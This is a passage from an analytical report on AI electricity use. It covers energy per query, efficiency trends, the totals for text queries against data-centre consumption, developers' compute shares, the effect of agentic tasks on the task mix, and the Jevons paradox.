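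Google does not seem to have updated the figure since. Its latest environmental report, released on 30 June 2026 (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*), again gives the 33-fold fall "over a twelve-month period", according to the newsletter article *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. The IEA reasonably thinks that energy per query has probably fallen further since 2025, but it has no measurement of how far. The median Gemini prompt would have used 0.024 Wh by May 2026 if its energy use fell tenfold a year, or 0.06 Wh if it fell fourfold.

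### What happens when the task stays the same

Prices are a broader test, because many companies publish them and researchers can hold the quality of the work constant. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run models on three sets of test questions between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

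The table shows results for the models that offered the best combination of score and price. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, the second test has competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified has real software problems. The figures in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Test | Yearly fall in price, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, with cheaper hardware removed |
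|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7–32) | Too little data | Too little data |

Prices can fall because companies accept lower profits, so the middle column, which covers open-weight models, is a better guide to technical progress. Anyone can host these models, and competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. The last column removes the effect of cheaper chips, leaving a fall of about threefold a year from better models and software. Combining that with the IEA's 30–40% for more efficient chips suggests that energy per task is falling a little over fourfold a year. The statistical uncertainty runs from about 2 to 11, so a tenfold fall is possible but close to the upper limit.

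This agrees with the fourfold result from the training data and is better evidence because it comes from running models. It is still indirect because electricity is only part of the cost.

The rate also depends on how hard the task is. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The energy used by a simple text query may therefore be falling much more slowly than that used by a difficult one, because small models could already handle simple queries.

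Prices per token can also be misleading, because a newer model may use many more tokens to do the same job. The IEA mentions industry reports that these prices have fallen by orders of magnitude over several years. Gundlach and colleagues count the tokens used, which is one reason they found slower progress than an earlier study, which estimated that token prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured energy directly. They ran small models that fit on a personal computer or workstation, one query at a time, and divided the share of correct answers by the energy used. This ratio improved 18-fold in 16 months, or 8.7-fold a year. Better models contributed a factor of 3 and better chips a factor of 5.9.

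That is close to the IEA's tenfold, but much of the improvement may be in accuracy. The success rate of the best local model rose from 23% to 71% between 2023 and 2025, also a factor of about three. An 18-fold gain in correct answers per joule could therefore mean only a sixfold fall in the energy of each attempt. The contribution from chips is far above the 30–40% a year that the IEA gives for leading processors. It measures how much personal hardware improved over a short period, and applying that rate to data centres would be risky.

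### Where the savings come from

The largest savings come from getting a smaller model to do the work of a larger one. Developers can do this by distillation, training a small model on a larger model's outputs. Google uses distillation for its Flash models, and *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* puts the energy saving at five- to tenfold. A service can also save energy by choosing a model for each query. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a service that divided 80 million queries a day among four small models and one large one. When it assigned 80% of queries correctly, the service used 64% less energy than if the large model had answered them all.

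Mixture-of-experts models can also save energy by using only some of their parameters for each token. In tests by Chung and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses three billion for each token needed 3.56 times less energy per token than a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters. But the 235-billion-parameter version, which uses 22 billion for each token, needed more energy than the 32-billion-parameter model because holding the whole model in memory takes more GPUs, all of which draw power.

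Batching cut the energy per token by three to five times in the same tests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a larger effect, with a batch of 64 queries giving 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule as a single query. The gain levels off once the chip is fully busy, which happened at a batch of around 512 for one coding model. A service that already runs full batches has little more to gain from batching.

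Lower numerical precision saves memory as well as time, but it does not always save energy. Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models. The result depended on the size of the batch:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy with 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | 30% more |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | 1% more |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | 11% less |

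Converting numbers between formats adds work, and a small batch has too little arithmetic for the faster format to make up for it. This is not true of every system. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that, in tests on local models, moving to four-bit numbers cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 for each step down in precision. The software and the chip seem to matter as much as the number of bits.

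Speculative decoding uses a small model to predict the next few tokens and a large model to check them together. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens per pass instead of one. The Microsoft researchers cite speed increases of two to three times. These are throughput gains, not measured energy savings, and wrong predictions waste some of the computation.

Newer chips cut the energy use of some tasks much more than others. In the comparison by Chung and colleagues described above, the B200's median energy saving over the H100 was 35% for language models, 15% for images and 4% for video. The two chips came out roughly two years apart, so even the saving for text equals an efficiency gain of about 24% a year, slightly below the IEA's 30–40%. The IEA's figure is for arithmetic operations per watt, and a chip that can do more operations per watt does not always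 complete a task with proportionally less energy.

The newer B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons. Most of the exceptions came when users needed very fast answers, because two H100s could then share the work and handle a larger batch than one B200.

Finally, operators can reduce the electricity used for cooling and power conversion. Lowering a data centre's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its total use by a quarter for the same computing. Operators can make this saving only once, and the IEA notes that choices made when a site is built largely determine its PUE. At Google's average of 1.09, removing all the remaining overhead would save only 8%.

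### How much further could it fall?

The Microsoft researchers estimate that improvements already in use somewhere, or close to it, could reduce the energy per query by a further factor of 8 to 20. They expect large services to adopt these improvements within the next generation of models or hardware. The table shows the possible gain from each source and the two combinations that produce the 8 to 20 range. Each value in the third column is the result of applying one type of improvement alone to their median short query of 0.31 Wh.

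| Source of the gain | Range of factors | Short query with this gain alone (Wh) | Cautious combination | Optimistic combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5–10 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Serving software | 1.5–5 | 0.11 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chips and data centres | 1.5–2.5 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **All three multiplied** | | | **about 8** | **20** |

Multiplying the highest factors gives 125, but the researchers reject that total because the methods overlap and involve trade-offs. Their own range would cut the energy use of a short query to 0.015–0.04 Wh.

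These are forecasts that combine separate studies, not results from one service that made all the changes. They also depend on smaller models remaining good enough. The researchers point out that Google's 33-fold fall is similar in size, but this is limited support because Google seems to have started out much less efficient than their 0.31 Wh baseline. They give no date for the savings. If the changes took two years, an 8- to 20-fold fall would mean 2.8- to 4.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate and well below tenfold.

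### The same task or a bigger one?

All these rates apply only when the work stays the same. People often use a better model to do something harder, or to get a better answer to the same question. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of achieving a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold.

Both can happen at once because the last improvements in quality take so much more computation. In their example, the price of computation falls tenfold, but scoring one percentage point higher takes 100 times as much computation, so the best available answer costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA-Diamond, they associate about half of the measured progress with higher spending on each run.

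A long reasoning query uses about 13 times as much energy as a short one, according to the Microsoft estimates. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, someone who switches from short answers to reasoning cancels out nearly two years of progress. Switching to agent tasks, which use about 440 times the energy by Bahi's reference values, cancels out more than four years. At the IEA's tenfold rate, the first switch would cancel out about one year and the second more than two and a half. An agent may do hours of work for that electricity, so higher energy per task does not mean that AI has become less efficient.

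## What do all text queries add up to, and where does the rest go?

Ten billion text queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use between 1 and 4 TWh of electricity a year. AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, so even on generous assumptions text queries would account for little more than 2% of that. Research at the leading AI companies and the recommendation systems of Google and Meta probably use several times as much as text queries. More than half of the electricity seems to go to users and purposes that no public source identifies.

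### The IEA's calculation

The IEA works out the total for text in a box of its report headed "How much compute does AI actually need?". It takes its "generous" blended average of 1 Wh per query, three to four times the companies' own figures, and assumes 10 billion queries a day:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year

The table compares this with two lower estimates. The last two columns give each total as a share of the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025 and of the 155 TWh that AI-focused ones used.

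| Assumption | Electricity per year (TWh) | Share of all data centres | Share of AI-focused data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in mid-2025: 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.34 Wh | 0.31 | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 10 billion queries a day at 0.3 Wh | 1.1 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh | 3.65 | 0.8% | 2.4% |

At 1 Wh per query, people would have to send 425 billion queries a day, or more than 50 for every person on Earth, to use all 155 TWh. Errors in the energy per query are unlikely to explain the gap, because the average would have to be over 40 Wh, close to the IEA's figure for an agent with reasoning.

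### Prompts and tokens

The IEA assumes 10 billion text queries a day worldwide, to match the number of internet searches. That is four times the 2.5 billion daily prompts reported for ChatGPT in mid-2025. The ChatGPT count is now well over a year old, but even if use has doubled since then, it would be only half the IEA's worldwide figure.

Tokens are a better measure of the work than prompts, now that one prompt can set off dozens of calls to a model. According to *Anthropic is Winning*, from the stock-market newsletter podcastalpha, Google's Gemini models went from processing 10 billion tokens a minute to 16 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The newsletter is a weak source for this, and the figure may cover only some of Google's products.

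Gemini would handle 23 trillion tokens a day at 16 billion a minute. If they were all output, Google alone would be producing 77 billion chat answers of 300 tokens each per day, nearly eight times the IEA's number of queries. But many of the tokens are probably input, such as long documents and the contexts that agents read repeatedly.

The electricity used depends heavily on how many of the tokens are output, since new input takes far less energy per token. At the Microsoft researchers' rate of about 1 Wh per thousand output tokens, a year of this traffic would use 8.4 TWh if every token were output, and about 1 TWh if only a tenth were. Gemini alone may therefore use more than the IEA's total for text, or well under a third of it. Either way, it would be a small part of 155 TWh.

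### Two versions of the puzzle

AI companies are each seeking tens of gigawatts of new capacity, while 3.65 TWh a year for text queries equals a steady draw of only 0.4 GW. The IEA concludes that most of the planned capacity must be meant for other work, and suggests model training, video and images, agents, and business uses that public figures don't yet cover. None of the companies that publish energy per query has said how it will divide its capacity among these uses.

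Ritchie's "missing" energy puzzle is about electricity that data centres have already used. That electricity is counted in the IEA's total, which is estimated from the number of servers shipped and the power they draw. The total can therefore be right even if nobody outside the companies knows what the servers are doing. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI spread thinly across the internet, in search summaries, social media feeds, content moderation, advertising and translation.

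### Who has the chips

We can narrow the question by looking at which companies use the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025 in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would give the same peak speed. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, especially DeepMind's, which runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

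Together the five have 6.1 million. Assuming that chips start running three months after they are sold, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working total at about 16 million, which gives the five a 38% share. If the delay is six months, the working total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half.

OpenAI has also disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 1.13 GW over 2025, which comes to 9.9 TWh if the chips ran at full power all year. Scaling that up in proportion to computing capacity gives about 35 TWh for the five developers.

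The table uses both methods. It assumes that all five split their computing evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI did in 2025. The third row covers the AI that Google and Meta use in their main businesses, explained below.

| Use | Share of world AI computing | Electricity, scaled from OpenAI's power (TWh) | Share of 155 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training at the five developers | 19% | 17 | 11% |
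| Serving users at the five developers | 19% | 17 | 11% |
| Recommendation, advertising and other internal uses at Google and Meta | 10% | 9 | 6% |
| Everything else | 52% | 112 | 72% |

The two methods' results for the named uses differ by nearly a factor of two. One reason is that the 155 TWh covers whole data centres, including cooling, ordinary servers and older chips that do less computing per watt. The estimates also come from different organisations with different methods. By either method, though, most AI computing happens outside the companies with well-known chatbots, or in parts of Google and Meta that have little to do with chatbots.

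### Training runs and research

Ritchie cites a reported 0.31 TWh of electricity for training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The first table's estimate for a year of ChatGPT prompts happens to be the same. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

The reported figure for the electricity used to train Grok 4 may be too low. Epoch AI assumes that ordinary training on a close relative of the H100 runs at 15–35% of the chip's peak speed. If Grok 4's training ran at that rate, and each H100 drew 1.45 kW including its share of the server and other equipment, the training would have used 0.6 to 1.4 TWh. But even 1.4 TWh is under 1% of 155 TWh, and few companies train models that large.

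Before the final training run of a model, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) report that final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax.

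Dividing 0.31 TWh by these shares gives 1.4 to 3.2 TWh for all the research behind a model like Grok 4. If the half of OpenAI's computing capacity used for research ran at 70% of peak power, which the Microsoft researchers consider typical, it would have used about 3.5 TWh in 2025. The two results are for different companies and the first is very rough, but they suggest that a leading developer's research uses a few terawatt-hours a year, about as much as the IEA's total for the world's text queries.

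Spending is an imperfect guide to electricity use here, because a dollar spent on research may buy less electricity than a dollar spent on a final run. Denain and Wu point out that chips are less busy during research because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments.

### Inside OpenAI

The same gap appears in the figures for a single company, OpenAI. Half of its 1.13 GW, again at 70% of peak, gives about 9.5 GWh a day for serving users. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, at 0.34 Wh each, use 0.85 GWh, or 9% of that.

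Some of the other 91% goes to running models for software developers who pay for access, running coding agents, generating images and video, and keeping spare machines for busy periods. The 0.34 Wh figure may also leave out a good deal, such as reasoning or idle servers. If ChatGPT prompts used all the electricity for serving users, they would average 3.8 Wh each. The average for everything people do in ChatGPT is probably between 0.34 and 3.8 Wh, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing one well-documented number.

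### Images and video

The known volumes of AI video are far too small to explain the rest, even though each clip uses a lot of electricity. At Bahi's reference value of 124 Wh per clip, people would have to make about 340 million clips a day to use a tenth of the 155 TWh. If a typical clip used 470 Wh, they would still have to make 90 million a day. Google announced 40 million Veo 3 videos in seven weeks, or about 0.8 million a day.

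Generating a billion images a day at 1.2 Wh each would use 0.44 TWh a year, less than half a percent of the total.

Veo is one service, and its figure dates from 2025. Chinese companies also run popular video generators and may serve many more clips. Video is important to some of these companies. MiniMax, for example, earned 32.7% of its 2025 revenue from its Hailuo video models, and Denain and Wu estimate that one of these, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of the company's spending on final training runs that year. But MiniMax's research budget for computing was $141 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Only a very large uncounted volume of video would change the world total much.

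### Agents

Agents are a better explanation for 2026 than for 2025. About 14 million people using agents as much as Hausfather, at 3.0 kWh a day, would account for a tenth of the 155 TWh. That many programmers may well have access to coding agents, but few are likely to have used them that heavily in 2025.

The companies' computing capacity also limits how much electricity their models can use. OpenAI estimated in a leaked memo that Anthropic, whose Claude models are popular for coding, had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. That capacity would use 12 TWh if it ran at full power for a year. About 40% of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to serving users, so the maximum for serving Claude is 5 TWh, or 3% of the total. This limit is generous, because Anthropic had much less capacity for most of the year.

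Growth since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because newer systems handle agents' work better. The 4.6-fold figure measures what the chips could do if they all ran agents, not how many did.

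### Search, advertising and recommendation

Ritchie favours this explanation, and the evidence for it, though indirect, is better than for video or agents. Meta uses large AI models to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about half of Meta's AI computing went to such systems at the end of 2025. The estimate is based on Meta's statement that most of its 2025 investment would go to its core business, and on industry analysts' estimates of 50–60%. The possible range is about 20% to 67%.

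Meta attributes part of its growth in 2025 to trillions of AI-powered recommendations every day. If each used a hundredth of a watt-hour, one trillion a day would use 10 GWh, the same as the IEA's total for 10 billion queries. Nobody seems to have measured the energy of a recommendation, but services at this scale can use more electricity than chatbots even if each task uses very little.

Google says that around half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI's central estimate is that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half, including for the AI summaries in Google Search, which leaves 43% for other purposes such as advertising, translation, maps and self-driving cars. These other purposes and Meta's recommendation systems together use about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, or 10% of the world's working total (the third row of the table above).

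The worldwide figure for recommendation and advertising must be higher, because the estimate leaves out TikTok, Amazon and every other company with a feed or an online shop. Some of these systems may also run in ordinary data centres, and those would not account for any of the 155 TWh. Ritchie notes that the distinction between the two types of data centre is not always clear.

### Business use and rented chips

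Companies increasingly use AI through software they already have or by calling a model from their own programs, and counts of chatbot prompts miss much of this use. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks that this could take up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet, and that OpenAI's disclosed capacity probably excludes it. Serving Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft took roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

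Other customers rent the chips and bring their own models. Epoch AI's list of likely users includes smaller developers of language models, services that run open-weight models, and companies working on robotics, biology, audio and video, but the list doesn't show how much computing each uses. These customers must account for most of the 52–72% under "everything else", which also includes overheads that the table can't separate out. This is the least satisfactory part of the account for a planner because it is the largest and the least documented.

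### Idle capacity

Some electricity powers spare servers while they sit idle. These servers accounted for about a tenth of the energy of Google's text prompts. The Microsoft researchers' 31% allowance for running a whole service covers idle servers, uneven demand and networking.

Services with less predictable demand could waste more electricity on idle servers, but a server with eight H100s draws only about a quarter of its peak power when idle, compared with about 70% when working. Even if the world's AI servers were idle half the time, idling would account for only 27% of their electricity use. Chips in a warehouse or a half-built data centre use no electricity, so they distort an estimate of the total only if it counts them before they are running.

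### Has the balance shifted "decisively" to inference?

The IEA writes that AI's energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". It gives no figure or source for this, and two pages later it says the companies have not published a breakdown of their capacity. The claim may be right, but the agency does not have the data to call the shift decisive.

The best evidence comes from two companies' spending on computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training in 2024, when its cloud bill was $6.8 billion. By 2025 research and training took only about half of its computing spending, so OpenAI did move towards serving users, as the IEA's statement would suggest. Anthropic moved the other way. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026, the filing for its stock-market listing shows,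 it spent $8.9 billion on computing, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The 2025 figures came from press reports, so some of the change could be due to accounting.

Whether the IEA is right depends on what counts as "training". If only the final runs that produce released models count, it is almost certainly right. A company that uses half its computing for research, and a tenth of that half for final runs, devotes 5% of its total computing to final runs. If all the experiments count too, two of the leading developers show no decisive shift.

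Research and inference also overlap. Generating artificial training data means running a finished model, and so does much of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the results. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month. All of this is physically inference, but it is counted as research in the accounts, and users don't see the output.

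For AI as a whole, the IEA could be right even on the broad definition. If the five developers spend half their computing on research and training, that is 19% of the world's total. Inference would then make up at least 70% if everyone else spent no more than 18% of their computing on research and training. This seems possible, because many of the others serve recommendations or run models that someone else trained. But some rent chips to train models, and recommendation systems need training too.

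*The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, takes the shift to inference as a sign that future data centres may be fairly modest in size and close to cities, instead of remote, gigawatt-scale training campuses. Its author, who advised on the IEA's 2025 report and reviewed it, also observes that energy per chatbot query is "telling us less and less" about AI's total demand. The point about queries holds whatever the split between training and inference, but the claim about data centres' size and location needs better evidence than the IEA has provided.

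### What companies disclose and what the rules require

Most of the useful numbers in this section come from financial documents. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed how much they spent on computing for research when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic's split comes from its listing. Google's finance chief gave the share of computing that goes to its cloud business. These disclosures are in dollars or percentages because investors want to know about costs, so estimating electricity use from them takes several assumptions. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI has published its power capacity over several years, but it has not said how much electricity that capacity uses.

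Google and OpenAI have each published an energy figure for text queries, but neither has published the total for all its AI services or the energy used by video and agents.

The IEA asks for "more systematic energy consumption disclosures" and closer cooperation with the technology sector. It wants to know the full mix of work new data centres will do, and how energy per query will change as reasoning and agents become normal. It does not propose a standard format or say that disclosure should be compulsory.

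European Union laws require some companies to document or report their energy use but, as adopted, don't require them to divide it by type of work, such as training models, ranking advertisements or answering questions. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a follow-up regulation of 2024, data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment report their yearly electricity and water use, among other things, to an EU database. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this to the EU's AI Office on request, with exemptions for some open models.

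## How does the mix of tasks change total demand?

A small number of heavy tasks can use most of AI's electricity. By the IEA's figures, agents with reasoning use half of the energy once they make up 0.6% of tasks, and 95% once they make up 10%. Efficiency gains can outweigh such a shift only if energy per task falls fast enough and the number of tasks does not grow too quickly. Data from developers show their work moving rapidly towards reasoning and coding. It is less clear whether cheaper AI also raises total consumption, as the Jevons paradox would suggest. Most estimates of how buyers respond to lower prices suggest it does not in the short run.

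### Shares and averages

AI's total energy use is a sum over types of task. For each type, it adds the number of tasks multiplied by the energy each one takes. This is the same as:

Total energy = number of tasks × average energy per task

The average depends on the mix. Suppose people use AI for only two things, text queries at 0.31 Wh and agentic tasks with reasoning at 50 Wh. Both are the IEA's GPU-only values, and the second is a calculation from benchmark results. If agents make up a share *s* of all tasks, then:

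Average energy (Wh) = 0.31 × (1 − *s*) + 50 × *s*

| Agents' share of tasks | Average energy per task (Wh) | Agents' share of energy | Average if every task needs a tenth of the energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 0.36 | 14% | 0.04 |
| 0.62% | 0.62 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.81 | 62% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 95% | 0.53 |

The halfway point comes at one agentic task for every 161 text queries, because an agentic task uses 161 times as much energy.

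If agents' share of tasks rises from 1% to 10% while every task becomes ten times more efficient, the average falls by about a third, from 0.81 to 0.53 Wh per task. Total demand then rises only if the number of tasks grows by more than about half. That much growth is plausible, since the IEA reports that major providers' active users tripled in a year. If the number of tasks also tripled, total demand would nearly double.

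The result in this example depends mostly on the tenfold efficiency gain. Multiplying agents' share of tasks by ten cannot raise the average energy per task more than tenfold, however much energy an agent uses, so a tenfold gain always offsets it. Here, a 6.5-fold gain would be enough to break even. With a fourfold gain, which is closer to the likely yearly rate, the average would rise to 1.3 Wh, and total demand would increase by 64% even if the number of tasks stayed the same. If agents reached 30% of tasks, even a tenfold gain would fall short, because without it the average would be 19 times its starting value.

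These results also depend on the type of agent. The IEA's agent without reasoning uses 1.14 Wh per task, so such agents would have to make up 21% of tasks to use half of the energy. Raising their share from 1% to 10% would increase the average energy per task by only 23%. With Bahi's reference values of 0.34 Wh for a chat answer and 150 Wh for an agentic task, agents would use half of the energy if they made up just 0.23% of tasks.

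Counting the electricity used by the rest of the data centre would barely change these break-even points, but uneven efficiency gains would change them more. Prices have fallen faster for difficult questions than for easy ones, and if energy follows the same pattern, the energy used per agentic task will fall faster than the energy used per text query. The example also assumes that agentic tasks stay the same size. People may respond to better efficiency by giving agents longer jobs, which would raise the energy per task even if the mix of tasks stayed the same.

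### A billion queries a day

*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* considers a milder shift, from short answers to long reasoning answers, in a service that handles a billion queries a day. The service needs about 0.7 GWh a day if every query is short and 1.7 GWh if 10% are long, with the long queries using about 60% of that 1.7 GWh. The increase is smaller than in the agent example because a long query uses about 13 times as much energy as a short one, compared with 161 times in the agent example.

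The Microsoft researchers then assume that each query becomes 1.5 to 3 times more efficient, a range they call very conservative. This brings the total down to 0.8 GWh, close to where it started. For comparison, they calculate that a 30 MW data centre running at 80% load uses just under 0.6 GWh a day.

The researchers assumed the 10% share because it puts roughly half of all tokens in long queries, which fits data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. But OpenRouter's figure counts every token that passes through a reasoning model, including the user's prompt, so it does not show how many answers are very long. The 10% share looks too high, at least for OpenRouter's users, because the average output there was about 400 tokens in late 2025, while the researchers' mix implies about 1,100.

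The model also leaves out tool use and the extra work of managing long contexts, so it is a better guide to reasoning answers than to agents.

### From one person's day to the power grid

Bahi offers a simple rule for scaling up personal use. A person whose AI use takes 24 Wh a day draws one watt on average, because a day has 24 hours. A billion such people draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. For any other amount:

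Average power for a billion people (GW) = watt-hours per person per day ÷ 24

He applies the rule to six daily profiles. The ranges in the table reflect the spread of estimates for each task.

| Profile | Tasks per person per day | Energy per person (Wh per day) | Power for a billion people (GW) | Range (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional chat | 5 chat answers | 1.7 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.2 |
| Daily chat | 20 chat answers, 3 reasoning answers | 21 | 0.9 | 0.3–5 |
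| Knowledge work | 30 chat answers, 10 reasoning answers, 5 long documents | 72 | 3.0 | 1.2–17 |
| Mixed day | 20 chat answers, 3 reasoning answers, 1 long document, 1 agentic task, 2 images | 176 | 7.3 | 2.9–19 |
| Images and video | 20 chat answers, 20 images, 2 videos | 279 | 12 | 1–90 |
| Agent-assisted development | 20 chat answers, 10 agentic tasks | 1,510 | 63 | 25–122 |

In the mixed day, the single agentic task accounts for 85% of the energy. If a billion people each ran ten agentic tasks a day, the tasks would use 550 TWh a year, nearly as much as the 565 TWh that the research firm Gartner projects all the world's data centres will use in 2026.

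Bahi presents the profiles as illustrations of scale, not forecasts. They leave out training, idle machines and future efficiency gains. The least reliable input is the estimate of 150 Wh per agentic task, which comes from one person's logs. With the IEA's figure of 50 Wh, the heaviest profile would draw 21 GW instead of 63 GW.

Cost is another reason not to read that profile as a forecast. Couch's coding agent used about 75 Wh per dollar spent. At that rate, ten tasks of 150 Wh each would cost a person $20 a day, and a billion people would spend $7.3 trillion a year.

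About 14 million people with the agent profile would use as much electricity as a billion people with the daily chat profile. The number of people who use AI is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity AI uses.

### How the real mix is moving

No public source counts the world's AI tasks by type, so the best evidence on the mix comes from OpenRouter. The IEA's *AI use on OpenRouter* (2026) charts activity on the service, but the agency does not offer the data for download.

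*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) breaks down that activity in more detail. The study, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens.

| Measure | Earlier level | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens passing through reasoning models | Negligible in early 2025 | Over 50% |
| Programming's share of tokens | About 11% in early 2025 | Over 50% |
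| Average prompt | About 1,500 tokens | Over 6,000 tokens |
| Average output | About 150 tokens | About 400 tokens |

Requests in which a model called a tool also accounted for a growing share of tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the typical request is now part of an agent-like loop rather than a single question. Programming drives most of the growth in prompt length, and coding requests often exceed 20,000 tokens of input. Developers on the service use Anthropic's models mainly for programming and other technical work, and those models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period.

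These are strong signs that developers have adopted coding agents, but they overstate the change for AI as a whole. OpenRouter serves people who build software, and its records do not include conversations in the ChatGPT or Gemini apps. Free trials also inflated the use of some models. The programming figures come from an automatic classifier applied to a sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses. Consistent tagging began only in May 2025, so the 11% for "early 2025" may date from later than the phrase suggests.

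Coding can also use less than half of the electricity when it accounts for half of the tokens, because coding requests consist mostly of low-energy input tokens. Suppose a coding request has 20,000 input tokens, a request of another type has 2,000, and both produce 400 output tokens. If each type accounts for half of all tokens and every request goes to the same model, coding uses 14% of the energy with the factors Cho and colleagues measured for a 27-billion-parameter model, and 39% with the factors Couch assumed. Caching would lower both figures, and using larger models for coding would raise them.

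Larger models probably do contribute to demand. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that programmers rely on models close to the best available, while people who use AI for role-play or translation choose considerably less capable ones. On both services, models well below the best one in capability handled at least 90% of tokens. Assuming that every task runs on the largest model would therefore overestimate demand.

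The 2026 data show that token volume is growing rapidly, but they show less about what the tokens are used for. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that the number of tokens handled by the leading model vendors on OpenRouter increased 11.1-fold in the year to April. Chinese open-weight models accounted for more than half of those tokens, up from almost nothing. Some of that growth came from OpenRouter attracting customers, so the figure is not a growth rate for the whole market.

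### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Better engines made coal power cheaper, and people found many new uses for it. Economists call any such increase in use a rebound, and a rebound larger than the original saving is the Jevons paradox.

The deciding factor is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If efficiency improves by a factor *k*, the price falls by the same factor and the elasticity *ε* stays constant, then:

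New energy use ÷ old energy use = *k*^(*ε* − 1)

Total energy falls if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one. With a tenfold efficiency gain and an elasticity of 0.5, people run 3.2 times as many tasks and total energy falls by 68%. With an elasticity of 1.2, they run almost 16 times as many and total energy rises by 58%.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that AI follows the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency gains increase total electricity use. Cheaper computation has consistently led to larger models, more intensive use and new applications, and each improvement in software gives people a reason to run more of it. The paper adds that data centres and chips are approaching physical limits to their efficiency, so further gains would offset less of the growth in use.

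The Microsoft researchers cite forecasts that ignored efficiency and were much too high. One from 1999 was that the internet could use half of US electricity by 2010, but data centres' share reached only about 2%. A 2015 projection put data centres at 8,000 TWh a year by 2030, more than eight times what the IEA now expects. These failures are a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but they are weaker evidence against a rebound, because data centres' consumption still grew. The researchers accept that lower energy per query can lead to more use, longer answers and higher total consumption.

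### What the price data show

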